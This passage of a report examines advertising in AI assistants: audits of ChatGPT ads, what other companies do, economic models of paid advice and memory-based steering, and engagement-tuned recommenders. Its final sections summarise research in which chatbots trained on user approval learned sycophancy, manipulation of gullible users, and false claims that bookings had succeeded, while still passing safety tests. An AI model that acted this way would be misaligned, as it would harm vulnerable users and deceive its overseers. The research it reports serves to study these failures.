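All of this is the company's own account of how its system should work. The most careful outside evidence comes from *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026 by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa. The researchers carried out a sock-puppet audit, which uses simulated user accounts and compares what each one receives. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports the main results. The team set up 91 accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial or ethnic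 make-up. Using 335 prompts, they held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

The ads looked conventional. Retailers and companies in the information sector accounted for about 57% of them, and most promoted a company rather than a particular product. ChatGPT displayed the ads clearly apart from its answers, as OpenAI had promised, but this separation in layout does not show that the ads had no influence on the answers.

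More surprisingly, accounts from poorer neighbourhoods had higher odds of receiving an ad. Each additional $1,000 in a neighbourhood's median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98. This effect compounds, so an account from a neighbourhood with a median income of $40,000 would have roughly 2.7 times the odds of one from a neighbourhood with a median of $90,000 (0.98^50 is about 0.36, and 1/0.36 is about 2.7). The 0.98 is rounded, and a true ratio between 0.975 and 0.985 would put the multiple between about 2.1 and 3.5. The calculation also assumes that the effect is equally strong at every level of income.

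The researchers found no significant relationship between race and ads, but they warn that their sample was too small to rule one out.

Lurie and colleagues cannot explain why the results differed by income, and they do not claim that OpenAI targets poorer people. Advertisers may have chosen certain audiences, or the simulated accounts may have produced different kinds of conversation. Location may also explain the difference, because OpenAI uses general location to choose ads. A discount retailer that advertises in certain areas could create a difference by income even if no one targeted income. The gap is probably wider among real users, since people in richer neighbourhoods can more easily afford a plan without ads.

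How often people see ads depends heavily on what they ask. The audit found about one ad for every 35 conversations. Marketing firms, which mostly test prompts about things people buy, report much higher rates. The marketing firm Evertune reviewed more than 400,000 responses and found ads in 13% of them, with a low of 6.7% for prompts about games (Robinson, 2026, *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*). The advertising company Floodlight ran 550 queries about consumer products and got ads on 16% of them, according to the Star-Telegram.

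The rate seems to have risen over the summer. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* describes a significant increase within about two weeks in July. In August, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reported on a study by SE Ranking, which sells search marketing tools. The study tested 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode. Each firm chose its own prompts, so these figures don't form a consistent series. An OpenAI spokesperson told AdExchanger that ads have no set frequency and appear only when relevant, so people who use ChatGPT mainly for personal conversations may see hardly any.

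OpenAI itself judges which ads are relevant, though, and some advertisers have reason to doubt its judgement. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) describes ads that drew clicks at a reasonable rate but had disappointing results afterwards. Shops earned $0.89 per visit from ChatGPT ads, compared with $2.45 from Google search ads, according to *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026).

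Floodlight's test provides weak evidence that advertisers aren't buying ChatGPT's recommendations along with their ads. If they were, the same brands should appear in both places, but the brand ChatGPT recommended was almost never the one advertising below the answer. However, only about 88 of the 550 queries produced an ad. Brands that ChatGPT already recommends also have less need to advertise there, so the recommended and advertised brands would differ anyway, and that difference could hide a modest bias towards advertisers. The test also wouldn't detect an answer that helps a whole category of sellers without naming any of them. Floodlight sells advertising services, so the finding that recommendations and ads go to different brands suits its business.

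### What other companies do

Qiu and Mei compiled the official positions of the main companies as of May 2026. Google and Microsoft have extended their existing advertising systems to their AI products, and neither offers advertisers a separate auction for those products. Ads from an existing Google search or shopping campaign can appear above, below or, in some countries, inside AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's search engine generates. In Google's Performance Max, the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and some images and text, and Google's software decides where the ads run, so an ad may appear next to an AI answer without the advertiser having chosen that placement.

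Microsoft places ads below the answers of its assistant, Copilot, and uses the whole conversation in a session to choose them. An "ad voice" introduces each ad by explaining its connection to the conversation. This might help users see why the ad is there, but it also gives the ad an introduction tailored to what they have just said, which a website banner lacks.

Meta's official documents, by contrast, disclose no paid placement inside its assistant, Meta AI. But Meta may use people's interactions with its AI to personalise the ads and other content they see across its platforms. A woman who described her debts to Meta AI might get a neutral answer and later see a loan ad on Instagram. A promise to keep answers independent of ads would not cover this, because the ad appears outside the assistant. She would also find it harder to connect the ad with the conversation than if it appeared directly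 below the answer.

Google has kept its Gemini assistant apart from its AI search products. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company insisted in January that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app. In May, Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of an ad product in the app. Google's statement does not rule out introducing ads later.

Anthropic has committed more broadly to keeping Claude ad-free, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on responses and no "unsolicited" product placements. That wording still allows Claude to recommend products to users who ask.

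Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, began experimenting with ads in 2024, according to Schneier on Security. It reportedly abandoned them in February 2026, the month ChatGPT's ads began, but the source is an anonymous website, *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?*, so that date may be unreliable. Perplexity still lets US users buy products without leaving its service. The company says that an algorithm ranks the listings and that advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products.

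Several other AI companies sell things, as Perplexity does. OpenAI has developed Instant Checkout, Microsoft has Copilot Checkout, and Google and Meta offer shopping features in their AI products. These matter for the conflict of interest because a company that handles a purchase knows the sale has happened and can charge a commission without waiting for the seller to report it. Qiu and Mei's comparison records the shopping features but not commission rates, so it does not show how much any company gains when a user buys one product rather than another.

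Amazon sells advertising as well as its own goods. Schneier on Security reported early in 2026 that its shopping assistant, Rufus, increasingly carried ads.

Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of paid ads for Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Even without an ad product, information about chats can reach advertising companies. Researchers at IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, examined nine chatbots and found that six passed chat titles or links to trackers, which are outside services that record what people do online. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, adds that when Grok users shared a conversation, the shared page sent TikTok a screenshot. Rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active. A title alone can reveal a good deal, since an assistant might give the woman's August conversation a title like "Help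 paying overdue rent".

The positions in the table date from May 2026 unless it gives another month.

| Company | Ads in or around the assistant | Shopping features | Promises and other uses of chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Below answers on Free and Go (October) | Instant Checkout | No ads on Plus, Pro or workplace plans; ads do not affect answers (October) |
| Google | Around and sometimes inside AI Overviews; also in AI Mode | Shopping in AI Mode | "No current plans" for ads in the Gemini app (January) |
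| Microsoft | Below Copilot's answers | Copilot Checkout and Brand Agents | Uses the whole session to choose ads |
| Meta | No paid placement disclosed | Shopping mode in Meta AI | May use AI interactions to personalise ads on its other platforms |
| Amazon | In Rufus (early 2026) | Rufus is itself a shopping assistant | No position in Qiu and Mei's comparison |
| xAI | No official documentation found | No position in Qiu and Mei's comparison | Shared Grok pages sent TikTok a screenshot (October) |
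| Perplexity | Reportedly ended in February | Instant Buy | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Anthropic | None | No shopping feature in Qiu and Mei's comparison | Claude will remain ad-free |

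## Why payments from sellers can bend advice, and what memory adds

OpenAI promises that advertisers do not affect ChatGPT's answers. Keeping that promise costs OpenAI money whenever the product that would earn it the most isn't the one that best suits the user. Economists have worked out in some detail when a paid adviser will accept that cost.

### The adviser's choice

Suppose an assistant has to recommend one of several products. Call the value of a product to the user u, in dollars and after she has paid for it. Call the payment that the company expects from the seller r. Good advice also earns the company something later, because satisfied users trust the assistant and return to it. Let θ (theta) stand for these later earnings per dollar of value to the user. If the company only wants to make money, it recommends the product with the highest

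r + θu.

If the woman with the two credit cards decides to borrow her rent, she might ask the assistant which loan to take. Loan A is worth $60 to her, and its lender pays the company $2. Loan B has higher fees, so it is worth only $50 to her, but its lender pays $10. A scores 2 + 60θ and B scores 10 + 50θ. Recommending B brings in $8 more now and loses 10θ dollars later, so the company recommends B whenever θ is below 0.8. If θ is 0.5, A scores 32 and B scores 35, so the company makes $3 more by recommending the loan that is worth $10 less to her.

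The payment r is an average over many users. If a lender pays $100 for each completed loan and one in ten users who receive the recommendation borrows, r is $10 per recommendation. The payment can bend advice only if it varies with what the assistant says. A fixed price per view of an ad below the answer does not, so r drops out of the comparison. Payment per click varies with the advice to some extent, since an answer that makes borrowing sound sensible will probably draw more clicks to a loan ad below it.

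### What sellers pay and what they offer

Advisers rarely know for certain which product suits a customer. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, build this doubt into a model of two sellers who each pay an adviser a commission on sales. The adviser believes with probability q that product A is the more suitable one. It also has a stake in getting the match right, because it fears a fine, wants future business or cares about the customer. They call this stake w, and it does the same work as θ multiplied by the difference in value to the user. The adviser recommends A only if q is at least

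q* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B)/(2w),

where f_A and f_B are the commissions. If they are equal, the cutoff is one half and the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit. With commissions of $2 and $10 and a stake of $20, the cutoff is 0.7, so an adviser who is 60% sure that A is better recommends B. If the stake falls to $8, the cutoff reaches 1 and only certainty would save A.

The sellers choose their commissions. If they have the same costs, they offer the same commission and the advice is unbiased, even when the adviser hardly cares about the customer. Both sellers simply pay such an adviser more. Bias appears when one seller has lower costs and can afford a higher commission. Recommending that seller's product somewhat more often is efficient because it is cheaper to make, but when commissions are hidden and the adviser cares little about the customer, the adviser recommends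 it too often. Inderst and Ottaviani conclude that forcing advisers to disclose commissions improves matters when they have a small stake in serving the customer well and makes matters worse when that stake is large.

Their customers are rational and discount advice that they expect to be biased. In the main model, the adviser also always recommends one of the two products, which leaves out the answer the woman may need most, asking her landlord for a payment plan. No seller pays for that answer, so when two lenders offer equal commissions, the advice is unbiased between them but still biased towards borrowing. Even a firm with a single product can be tempted to steer people towards buying. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) gives conditions under which a monopolist makes personalised recommendations that reduce welfare.

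We have so far assumed that the terms of loans A and B are fixed, but a seller that can count on being recommended may change its terms. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (De Cornière and Taylor, 2019) studies an intermediary that owns one of two sellers and steers people towards that seller when they are nearly indifferent between the two. If the sellers compete on price, the favoured one charges more because it can rely on the customers steered to it. Some users then get the wrong product, and the favoured product also becomes a worse deal. De Cornière and Taylor call this "conflict". Loans seem to fit this case, because lender B could raise its fees once the assistant recommended it regularly.

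In the opposite case, called "congruence", a seller earns more per customer by offering something better. A free website funded by advertising fits this case if advertisers pay more to appear beside good articles. If a biased search engine sends the site more readers, the site has more reason to invest in its articles. Users can end up better off despite some poor matches, as long as quality costs little to improve and the site and its rival are fairly similar. A duty to give unbiased advice therefore helps users under conflict but may hurt them under congruence. These results apply more directly to Amazon's shopping assistant than to ads in ChatGPT, because the intermediary in the model owns a seller instead of taking payments from one.

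### When users can leave

In 1998, Brin and Page warned about ad-funded search, using an example from their prototype of Google. Its top result for "cellular phone" was a study of the risks of phoning while driving. They thought a search engine that sold ads to phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They also expected the market to tolerate bias if it was subtle enough, such as a small ranking bonus for friendly companies.

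How much bias users will tolerate depends on how much effort it adds and whether they expect it. Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, model an intermediary that knows which of two stores each consumer prefers and earns money from visits to both. It chooses how often to send consumers to their preferred store first. Consumers sent to the other store first may go on to visit both, which earns the intermediary more. But each visit takes effort, and consumers who expect poor directions don't use the intermediary.

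If the effort of a visit is spread evenly across the population, the outcome in Hagiu and Jullien's equations depends on which store earns the intermediary more per visit, on average. When the less-liked store earns it more, the intermediary makes its recommendations no better than a coin toss. It can't gain by making them worse, because people would do the opposite. When the favourite earns it more, everybody goes straight there. They see the first pattern in fashion magazines, which earn most of their profit from ads and almost nothing from articles, and whose readers struggle to find the table of contents.

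These results assume a single intermediary that offers everyone the same accuracy and publicly commits to it before anyone decides whether to use the service. The commitment matters because, if people cannot observe the accuracy, the intermediary gains by lowering it once they start using the service. Rational consumers would expect this and treat every recommendation as no more informative than a coin toss. By that reasoning, OpenAI's promise of answer independence is valuable to OpenAI itself, but only if users have grounds to believe it.

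### Steering only some users

Memory undermines the assumption that everyone gets the same accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 users sometimes compare prices and would trust the assistant less if they found a better loan elsewhere. For them, θ is 1. The other 20 never compare, so bad advice does the company little harm, and their θ is 0.4. A company that cannot tell the two groups apart has to use the average, 0.88. That is above 0.8, so it recommends loan A to all 100.

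With memory, the company might recognise the 20 from their past conversations, because they ask for one suggestion, take it and never question it. It can then recommend B only to them. It gains $8 now and loses $4 later on each of them, for a net gain of $80, while the 20 users lose $200 in total. The average value per user falls only from $60 to $58, and the people most likely to complain still get good advice.

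Memory could also reduce steering. If 60 of the 100 never compared prices, the average θ would be 0.64, and a company without memory would recommend B to everyone. With memory, it would have a reason to recommend the better loan to the 40 who do compare. In both cases, a company with memory would concentrate its steering on the people least likely to detect it. These calculations describe incentives and aren't evidence that any company steers its users this way.

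Memory can also raise r. When a commission is a share of the price, the company earns more from users who will accept a more expensive product, and past conversations may show what a user has been willing to pay. They can also show when she is likely to buy. If the woman has mentioned that her rent is due on the first and her wages arrive on the fifth, a loan offer on the 30th reaches her when she has little time to compare lenders. If such timing raises the share of users who borrow from one in fifty to one in ten, the value of a $100 commission rises from $2 to $10 per recommendation.

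The longer she uses the assistant, the more she would lose by leaving it. According to *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), switching means teaching a new system her preferences from scratch, and the burden becomes psychological when the record is intimate. If a rival's answers were worth $5 a month more to her, but re-teaching it took effort she valued at $60, she would need a year to break even. The company loses little when a disappointed user stays anyway, so her θ is lower.

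*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI erodes most such switching costs, except when the user has a history of interactions that she cannot export. Companies may have little reason to let her export it. In the formal model in *Beyond Provenance* (2026), a monopolist does not voluntarily make memory portable. The paper leaves open whether competition would change this, since every established company benefits when memories are hard to move.

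Personalised answers also make it harder for a bad reputation to spread. In one version of Inderst and Ottaviani's model, the threat of losing future business after an unsuitable sale restrains the adviser. But Inderst and Ottaviani assume that everybody can see afterwards whether the product suited the customer. If two people ask an assistant with memory about loans, they may get different answers for good reasons, such as different debts and incomes. They can't tell by comparing the answers whether a payment also made a difference.

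### Products that look good for a while

A company with enough data may also learn which bad products have flaws that users take longest to notice. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, call a low-quality product "glossy" for as long as the user's experience doesn't reveal its flaws. In their model, a platform offers a user one product at a time, and she gradually learns which ones are good. The gloss wears off at random at a rate ρ (rho), so it lasts 1/ρ on average. Neither side knows which products are glossy unless the platform has data on how similar people have behaved, in which case the platform knows and the user doesn't realise it.

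If users soon discover that a product is worse than it looked, the platform does better to use what it knows about a user to guide her to better products, and both gain. If the product keeps looking better than it is, the platform earns more by offering it, and the user is worse off than if the platform had known nothing about her. A longer list of products then hurts her further, because it gives the platform more of these misleading products to choose from. A borrower would see the true cost of a loan whose only lure is a free first month by the second month, but a loan that postpones most of the interest to the final year could look cheap for a long time.

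The harmful result depends on the user's ignorance. If she understood what the platform knew, she could treat an offer of any product except the one she already thought best as a sign of manipulation. Acemoglu and colleagues show that there is then an equilibrium in which the platform cannot use its information at all. They justify assuming ignorance by arguing that most people do not understand what digital platforms can infer. An assistant that lists what it remembers about her would help only a little, because the platform in the model learns about gloss from other people's behaviour.

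### What holds companies back

Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, find that competing platforms divert users at least as much as a monopolist does. Platforms that compete for advertisers divert more than those that compete for consumers. Diversion falls as competing platforms become more alike, but memory probably increases diversion because an assistant that knows its user is harder for her to replace.

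Subscriptions help more. Hagiu and Jullien find that platforms that charge users for access have less incentive to divert them. A better service can charge a higher fee, so the company recovers part of the value it gives users, which amounts to a higher θ. In their earlier paper, such fees reduced diversion but generally did not eliminate it. OpenAI's Go plan combines both sources of income, charging $8 a month and showing ads, as Goldman reported at its launch.

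Such mixed plans can affect people who never see an ad. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single platform that sets the quality, amount of advertising and price of each plan. In the model, ads pay for a useful service for some people who would get nothing if the platform relied on subscriptions alone. But the middle plans become worse. This gives premium subscribers a poorer alternative, so the platform can charge them more for the same ad-free service. In some settings, a moderate limit on advertising leaves users better off overall than either a ban or no limit.

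Reputation discourages bias best when people can see the bias. A study by Farmer and Harding, cited in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026), found that explicit signs of a profit motive can lower what people will pay for products an AI recommends, compared with products a human recommends. Users may also become more guarded. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 US users of AI assistants in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. That is a drawback for a company that wants to use memory for advertising, though the survey measured only what people expected to do.

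Finally, an advertiser that pays for results does not want to show its ad to people who will never buy. The company then earns more by matching people with products that suit them, so r and u rise together. Ji and colleagues include this in their model by assuming that better service makes ads more valuable. They support the assumption with platforms' own descriptions of how they match ads, and acknowledge that existing studies do not measure the effect directly. The interests coincide only up to a point, because advertisers can measure purchases much more easily than benefits, and a desperate person who immediately accepts an expensive loan counts as a successful match.

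### How strong the pressure is

OpenAI has told investors to expect ad revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By August 31, 2026, tens of thousands of advertisers were paying it at an annual rate of $1 billion, the company announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The rate had been $100 million in March.

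Ad revenue grew very fast but was still well short of the plan. Even if ads had earned the August rate every day since February 9, OpenAI would have collected only about $560 million by the end of August. To reach $2.5 billion for the year, it would have needed more than $1.9 billion in the remaining four months, an annual rate of nearly $6 billion. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* reports that the company was counting on more markets, new ad formats and better measurement for its next phase of growth.

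There is a similar gap per user. Rijo reports on a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, who followed almost 1,900 online shops as ads spread from country to country. They estimate that ChatGPT earns about $1 a year in ad income from each free user, while the computing to answer that user's questions costs about $5. OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply ad income of about $40 a year per free user. Cheaper computing should narrow the gap between income and cost, but income would reach $40 only if each free user became forty times as valuable to advertisers.

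Advertisers may already be paying too much. Kaiser and Schulze calculate that a click on a ChatGPT ad is worth about $0.26 to a shop that wants the same return it gets from Google search ads. The largest account whose prices are publicly known paid $1.72 per click. One account is weak evidence about tens of thousands of advertisers, and some may be advertising to become better known rather than to make immediate sales. But if most shops face a similar gap, OpenAI will have to lower its prices or make each click worth more.

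It could make clicks more valuable in ways that users would welcome, such as showing a budgeting app only to people who want one. It could also draw more on memory, or put ads inside the answers. Rijo calls putting ads inside the answers the obvious fix, but says it could make people trust ChatGPT less. Kaiser and Schulze estimate that when ads arrived in a country, ChatGPT's free referrals to shops fell by 6 to 8% compared with EU countries that did not yet have ads. This may be because people trusted ChatGPT less, or because some clicked on an ad instead of a link in the answer.

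The theory also suggests that impatience makes bias worse. In Inderst and Ottaviani's reputation model, commissions rise when the adviser gives less weight to future profits, because it has less to lose from an unsuitable recommendation. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026), OpenAI was under pressure to justify an $852 billion valuation before an expected stock market listing. That gives it a reason to want revenue soon, but its ad projections are also based on having 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, so it has a lot to lose if people come to believe that advertisers can buy influence over its answers.

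## What systems learn when tuned for clicks, approval and sales

In the r + θu model, a company knows what each recommendation earns and decides how much to bias its advice. Advice can also become biased without anyone deciding that it should, simply because the company lets software adjust itself according to how people respond.

Software tuned for clicks, approval or sales repeatedly shows a user something, records what she does, and adjusts itself to get more of whatever response counts as success. Recommender systems, the programs that pick posts, videos and products for people, have worked this way for years.

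In an invented example, an assistant has two ways of answering the woman's question about rent. The first presents a loan as an ordinary way to get through a short month, and the second begins by suggesting that she ask her landlord for a payment plan. The loan ad below the answer is clicked by 2.2% of users who read the first and 2.0% of those who read the second. The software starts by giving each answer half the time. After every round, it multiplies each answer's share by its click rate and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The first answer gains 10% on the second each round, so after 24 rounds the software gives it nearly ten times as often (1.1^24 is about 9.8). This happens even though the code has a rule only about clicks and doesn't mention lenders.

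### Clicks and what people want

Clicks can mislead even a company with no conflict of interest. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. They compare it to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. The host would have been right to refill the bowl if it had held salad.

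In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's judgement counts as what she really wants. After each post, the impulsive side carries her on to the next one with probability p, whether or not she still wants to read. She can leave only when the impulse fails. The reflective side still wants more after each post with probability q. On average she reads 1/(1 − q) posts that she wants, followed by p/(1 − p) that she does not. If a wanted post is worth v to her and any post costs her W in time, the basic version of the model gives

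net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so that she wants ten posts. When p is 0.5, she reads 11 and her net benefit is 9. If the platform finds more compulsive posts and p rises to 0.9, she reads 19 and her net benefit falls to 1. At 0.95 she would read 29 and lose 9, so she stops visiting. Until she quit, the platform's figures would have improved steadily. If the platform instead leaves p at 0.5 and improves its posts until she wants 18 of them, she again reads 19, but her net benefit is 17. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform needs other information to tell them apart, such as what users say when asked.

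*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared how users rated tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and from a chronological feed. Twitter's ranking software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for two minutes. In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The users then rated both sets in mixed order. The study left out ads.

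The tweets chosen for engagement expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings normally vary) overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also showed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, users rated the engagement-ranked ones only slightly higher overall (0.06), and they rated the political ones lower than those in the chronological feed (−0.18). Yet Twitter had found in internal tests that the engagement-ranked feed made people spend more time on the site.

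No seller had paid for any of these tweets, so the gap came from what the software was tuned to maximise. A conflict of interest makes such a gap harder to close, because a company that sells ads earns money from the extra time users spend on its service. Ranking by users' stated preferences has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets that way, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It is also unclear whether such effects last, since large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant change in polarisation over periods of up to three months.

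### Rankings that earn money

Shopping sites can count sales as well as clicks. They usually put the most suitable products first, so a hotel at the top of the list may sell well because of its quality or because of its position. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) separated the two effects using data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown hotels to some users in random order. After cleaning, the data held about 4.5 million observations. A higher position made people more likely to click on a hotel, but once they had seen its details, its position made no difference to whether they booked it.

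A ranking influences people mainly by changing which options they consider. A travel site can sell more of its most profitable hotels by listing them higher, but somebody who opens several hotels' pages still compares them on their merits.

Expedia could apparently have helped its users and earned more at the same time. Compiani (2023), also working with Expedia data, computed a ranking that did better than Expedia's own for both consumers and revenue. A ranking that serves users badly may therefore be a sign of poor software as much as of greed.

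The conflict is sharper when a site also sells its own goods. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record what Amazon showed a panel of recruited shoppers. Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, ranked higher than products that looked similar in the data. The advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one Amazon gave to sponsored products.

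Outsiders cannot easily tell why this happens. Waldfogel (2024) points out that Amazon's products may have qualities that researchers cannot observe, so ranking them above similar-looking goods is not convincing proof of bias. Studies that measured visibility across whole marketplaces, instead of in single searches, have also found much less favouritism. If Amazon's software ranks products by expected sales, it may have learned to favour the company's brands because they sell well, without anyone telling it to.

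The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sued Amazon in September 2023. It alleges that the company deliberately ranks its own products above "ones that Amazon knows are of better quality", as Waldfogel quotes the complaint. The case also covers Amazon's treatment of sellers who charge less elsewhere. In October 2026 Amazon asked the judge to dismiss part of the case, according to Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, a campaign page that opposes the company. Rhodes (2026) reported in *Price Fixing* that both sides had filed their final pretrial answers by the end of November. A judge in Seattle is due to hear the case without a jury from March 29, 2027, so the FTC has yet to prove its claim about search results at trial.

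The FTC and 22 states brought a separate case over Amazon's ad prices on August 31, 2026 (Selyukh, 2026, *The U.S. sues Amazon again*). They allege that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion (Law360, *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*). Amazon (2026) denies this and says that the average price of a click on its sponsored search ads, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, while the share of clicks leading to a sale grew. If companies that spend millions on an auction can disagree with its owner about how it sets prices, an ordinary user has little chance of checking how it affects what she sees.

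### What targeted ads sell

*Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, by Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, describes how the advertising industry defends targeting on economic grounds and warns that regulation would hurt consumers too. Most research on targeted ads measures whether they get more clicks or sales, which shows whether they work for the advertiser but not whether the buyer could have done better.

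*Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2022) reports an online experiment in which each participant assessed products from ads targeted at them, competing products from ordinary search results, and products picked at random. The targeted products were more relevant than the random ones, but they tended to cost more and come from lower-quality vendors than the products in the search results. Participants were also less familiar with those vendors, according to Digital Content Next (2023), a trade body for publishers, many of which compete with targeted advertising for revenue.

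An auction could produce this pattern without any deception. High-margin vendors can afford to bid more per click, and little-known vendors need ads more because few people search for them by name. The experiment did not test these explanations, but it suggests that relevance is too low a standard for an ad, because an ad can match what people want and still lead them to a worse deal than they would have found by searching.

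By contrast, the longest experiment on whether ads make a service worse found that people with and without ads valued it about equally. For nine years, Facebook showed no ads in the feeds of a random group of its users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, asked 53,083 users, some with ads and some without, how much money they would need to give up Facebook for a time. Some of the offers to pay them were real, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. In the paper's 2024 version, the median user wanted $31.95 a month, and the results ruled out a loss from ads of more than 10% of that. Either ads bother people very little, or the useful ones make up for the annoying ones.

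Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, which owns Facebook, but the size and length of the experiment make the result hard to dismiss. A bigger limitation for studying conflicts of interest is that removing ads from a user's feed does not change how Facebook ranks everything else. If the business model had shaped that ranking, both groups would have experienced it. The amount people demand also reflects only the harms they notice. Someone who overpaid for a product because of an ad, and never found the cheaper one, would not value Facebook any less.

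### Systems that change the user

So far, people's tastes have been treated as fixed, and the software has had to find what suits them. A system that aims for engagement over many visits can also make its users easier to please. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, because nobody can directly observe real people's preferences.

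The researchers represented users' tastes as directions on a circle. All the users started near 130 degrees, and their tastes drifted depending on what they saw and expected to see. The researchers made users more predictable around 80 and 270 degrees, because a recommender can serve predictable users better. They then compared a recommender that was tuned only for immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find what worked best over the whole series of visits.

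The long-term recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues then valued the same choices by the tastes that users had at the start. By that measure, the long-term recommender's choices were worth almost nothing, scoring −0.08 against 1.99. By the tastes that users would have developed from random recommendations, the scores were −1.09 and 2.01. The long-term recommender had moved users towards tastes it could satisfy.

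Adding these two other measures to the recommender's goal largely solved the problem in the simulation. The corrected long-term recommender scored 6.21 by users' original tastes and 4.57 by the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations. But its engagement score dropped about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is a lot for a company to give up voluntarily. Carroll and colleagues say they designed the simulation so that the recommender could score higher by changing people's tastes. The simulation shows that ordinary software can find this strategy when it exists, but not how often it exists on real platforms.

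### Chatbots trained on approval

Companies train chatbots in a similar loop. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how this process can make a chatbot more likely to endorse false beliefs its users have expressed.

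The mathematics resembles that of the two answers about rent. The trained chatbot gives an answer with a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × e^(βr),

where r is the predicted score and β (beta) is how hard the training pushes. Suppose a chatbot starts by agreeing with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. With β at 1, it agrees 54% of the time, and with β at 2, 76%. A small bias in what people approve of can become a strong habit if the company trains hard enough.

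Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when the approval comes from users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had other language models play users and rate replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had trained to be safe. They then trained Llama on the ratings and repeated the process several times.

One set of conversations resembled therapy. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users tempted by them. The researchers then made only 2% of users open to such encouragement and gave them backgrounds implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to manipulate those users while treating the other 98% properly. It could also learn to target users by other differences in their backgrounds,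 so it did not need to be told who was gullible.

Another set involved travel bookings. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see this, and they gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead began to talk people out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Adding ordinary safety training, even up to three quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to identify the manipulative models. When only 2% of users had been open to manipulation, the scores looked the same as before training.

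These users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which manipulation would earn good ratings. Models have also become far more capable since 2024, which could make them better at either recognising manipulation or doing it. But Meta has since published two accounts of training chatbots on signals from real people.

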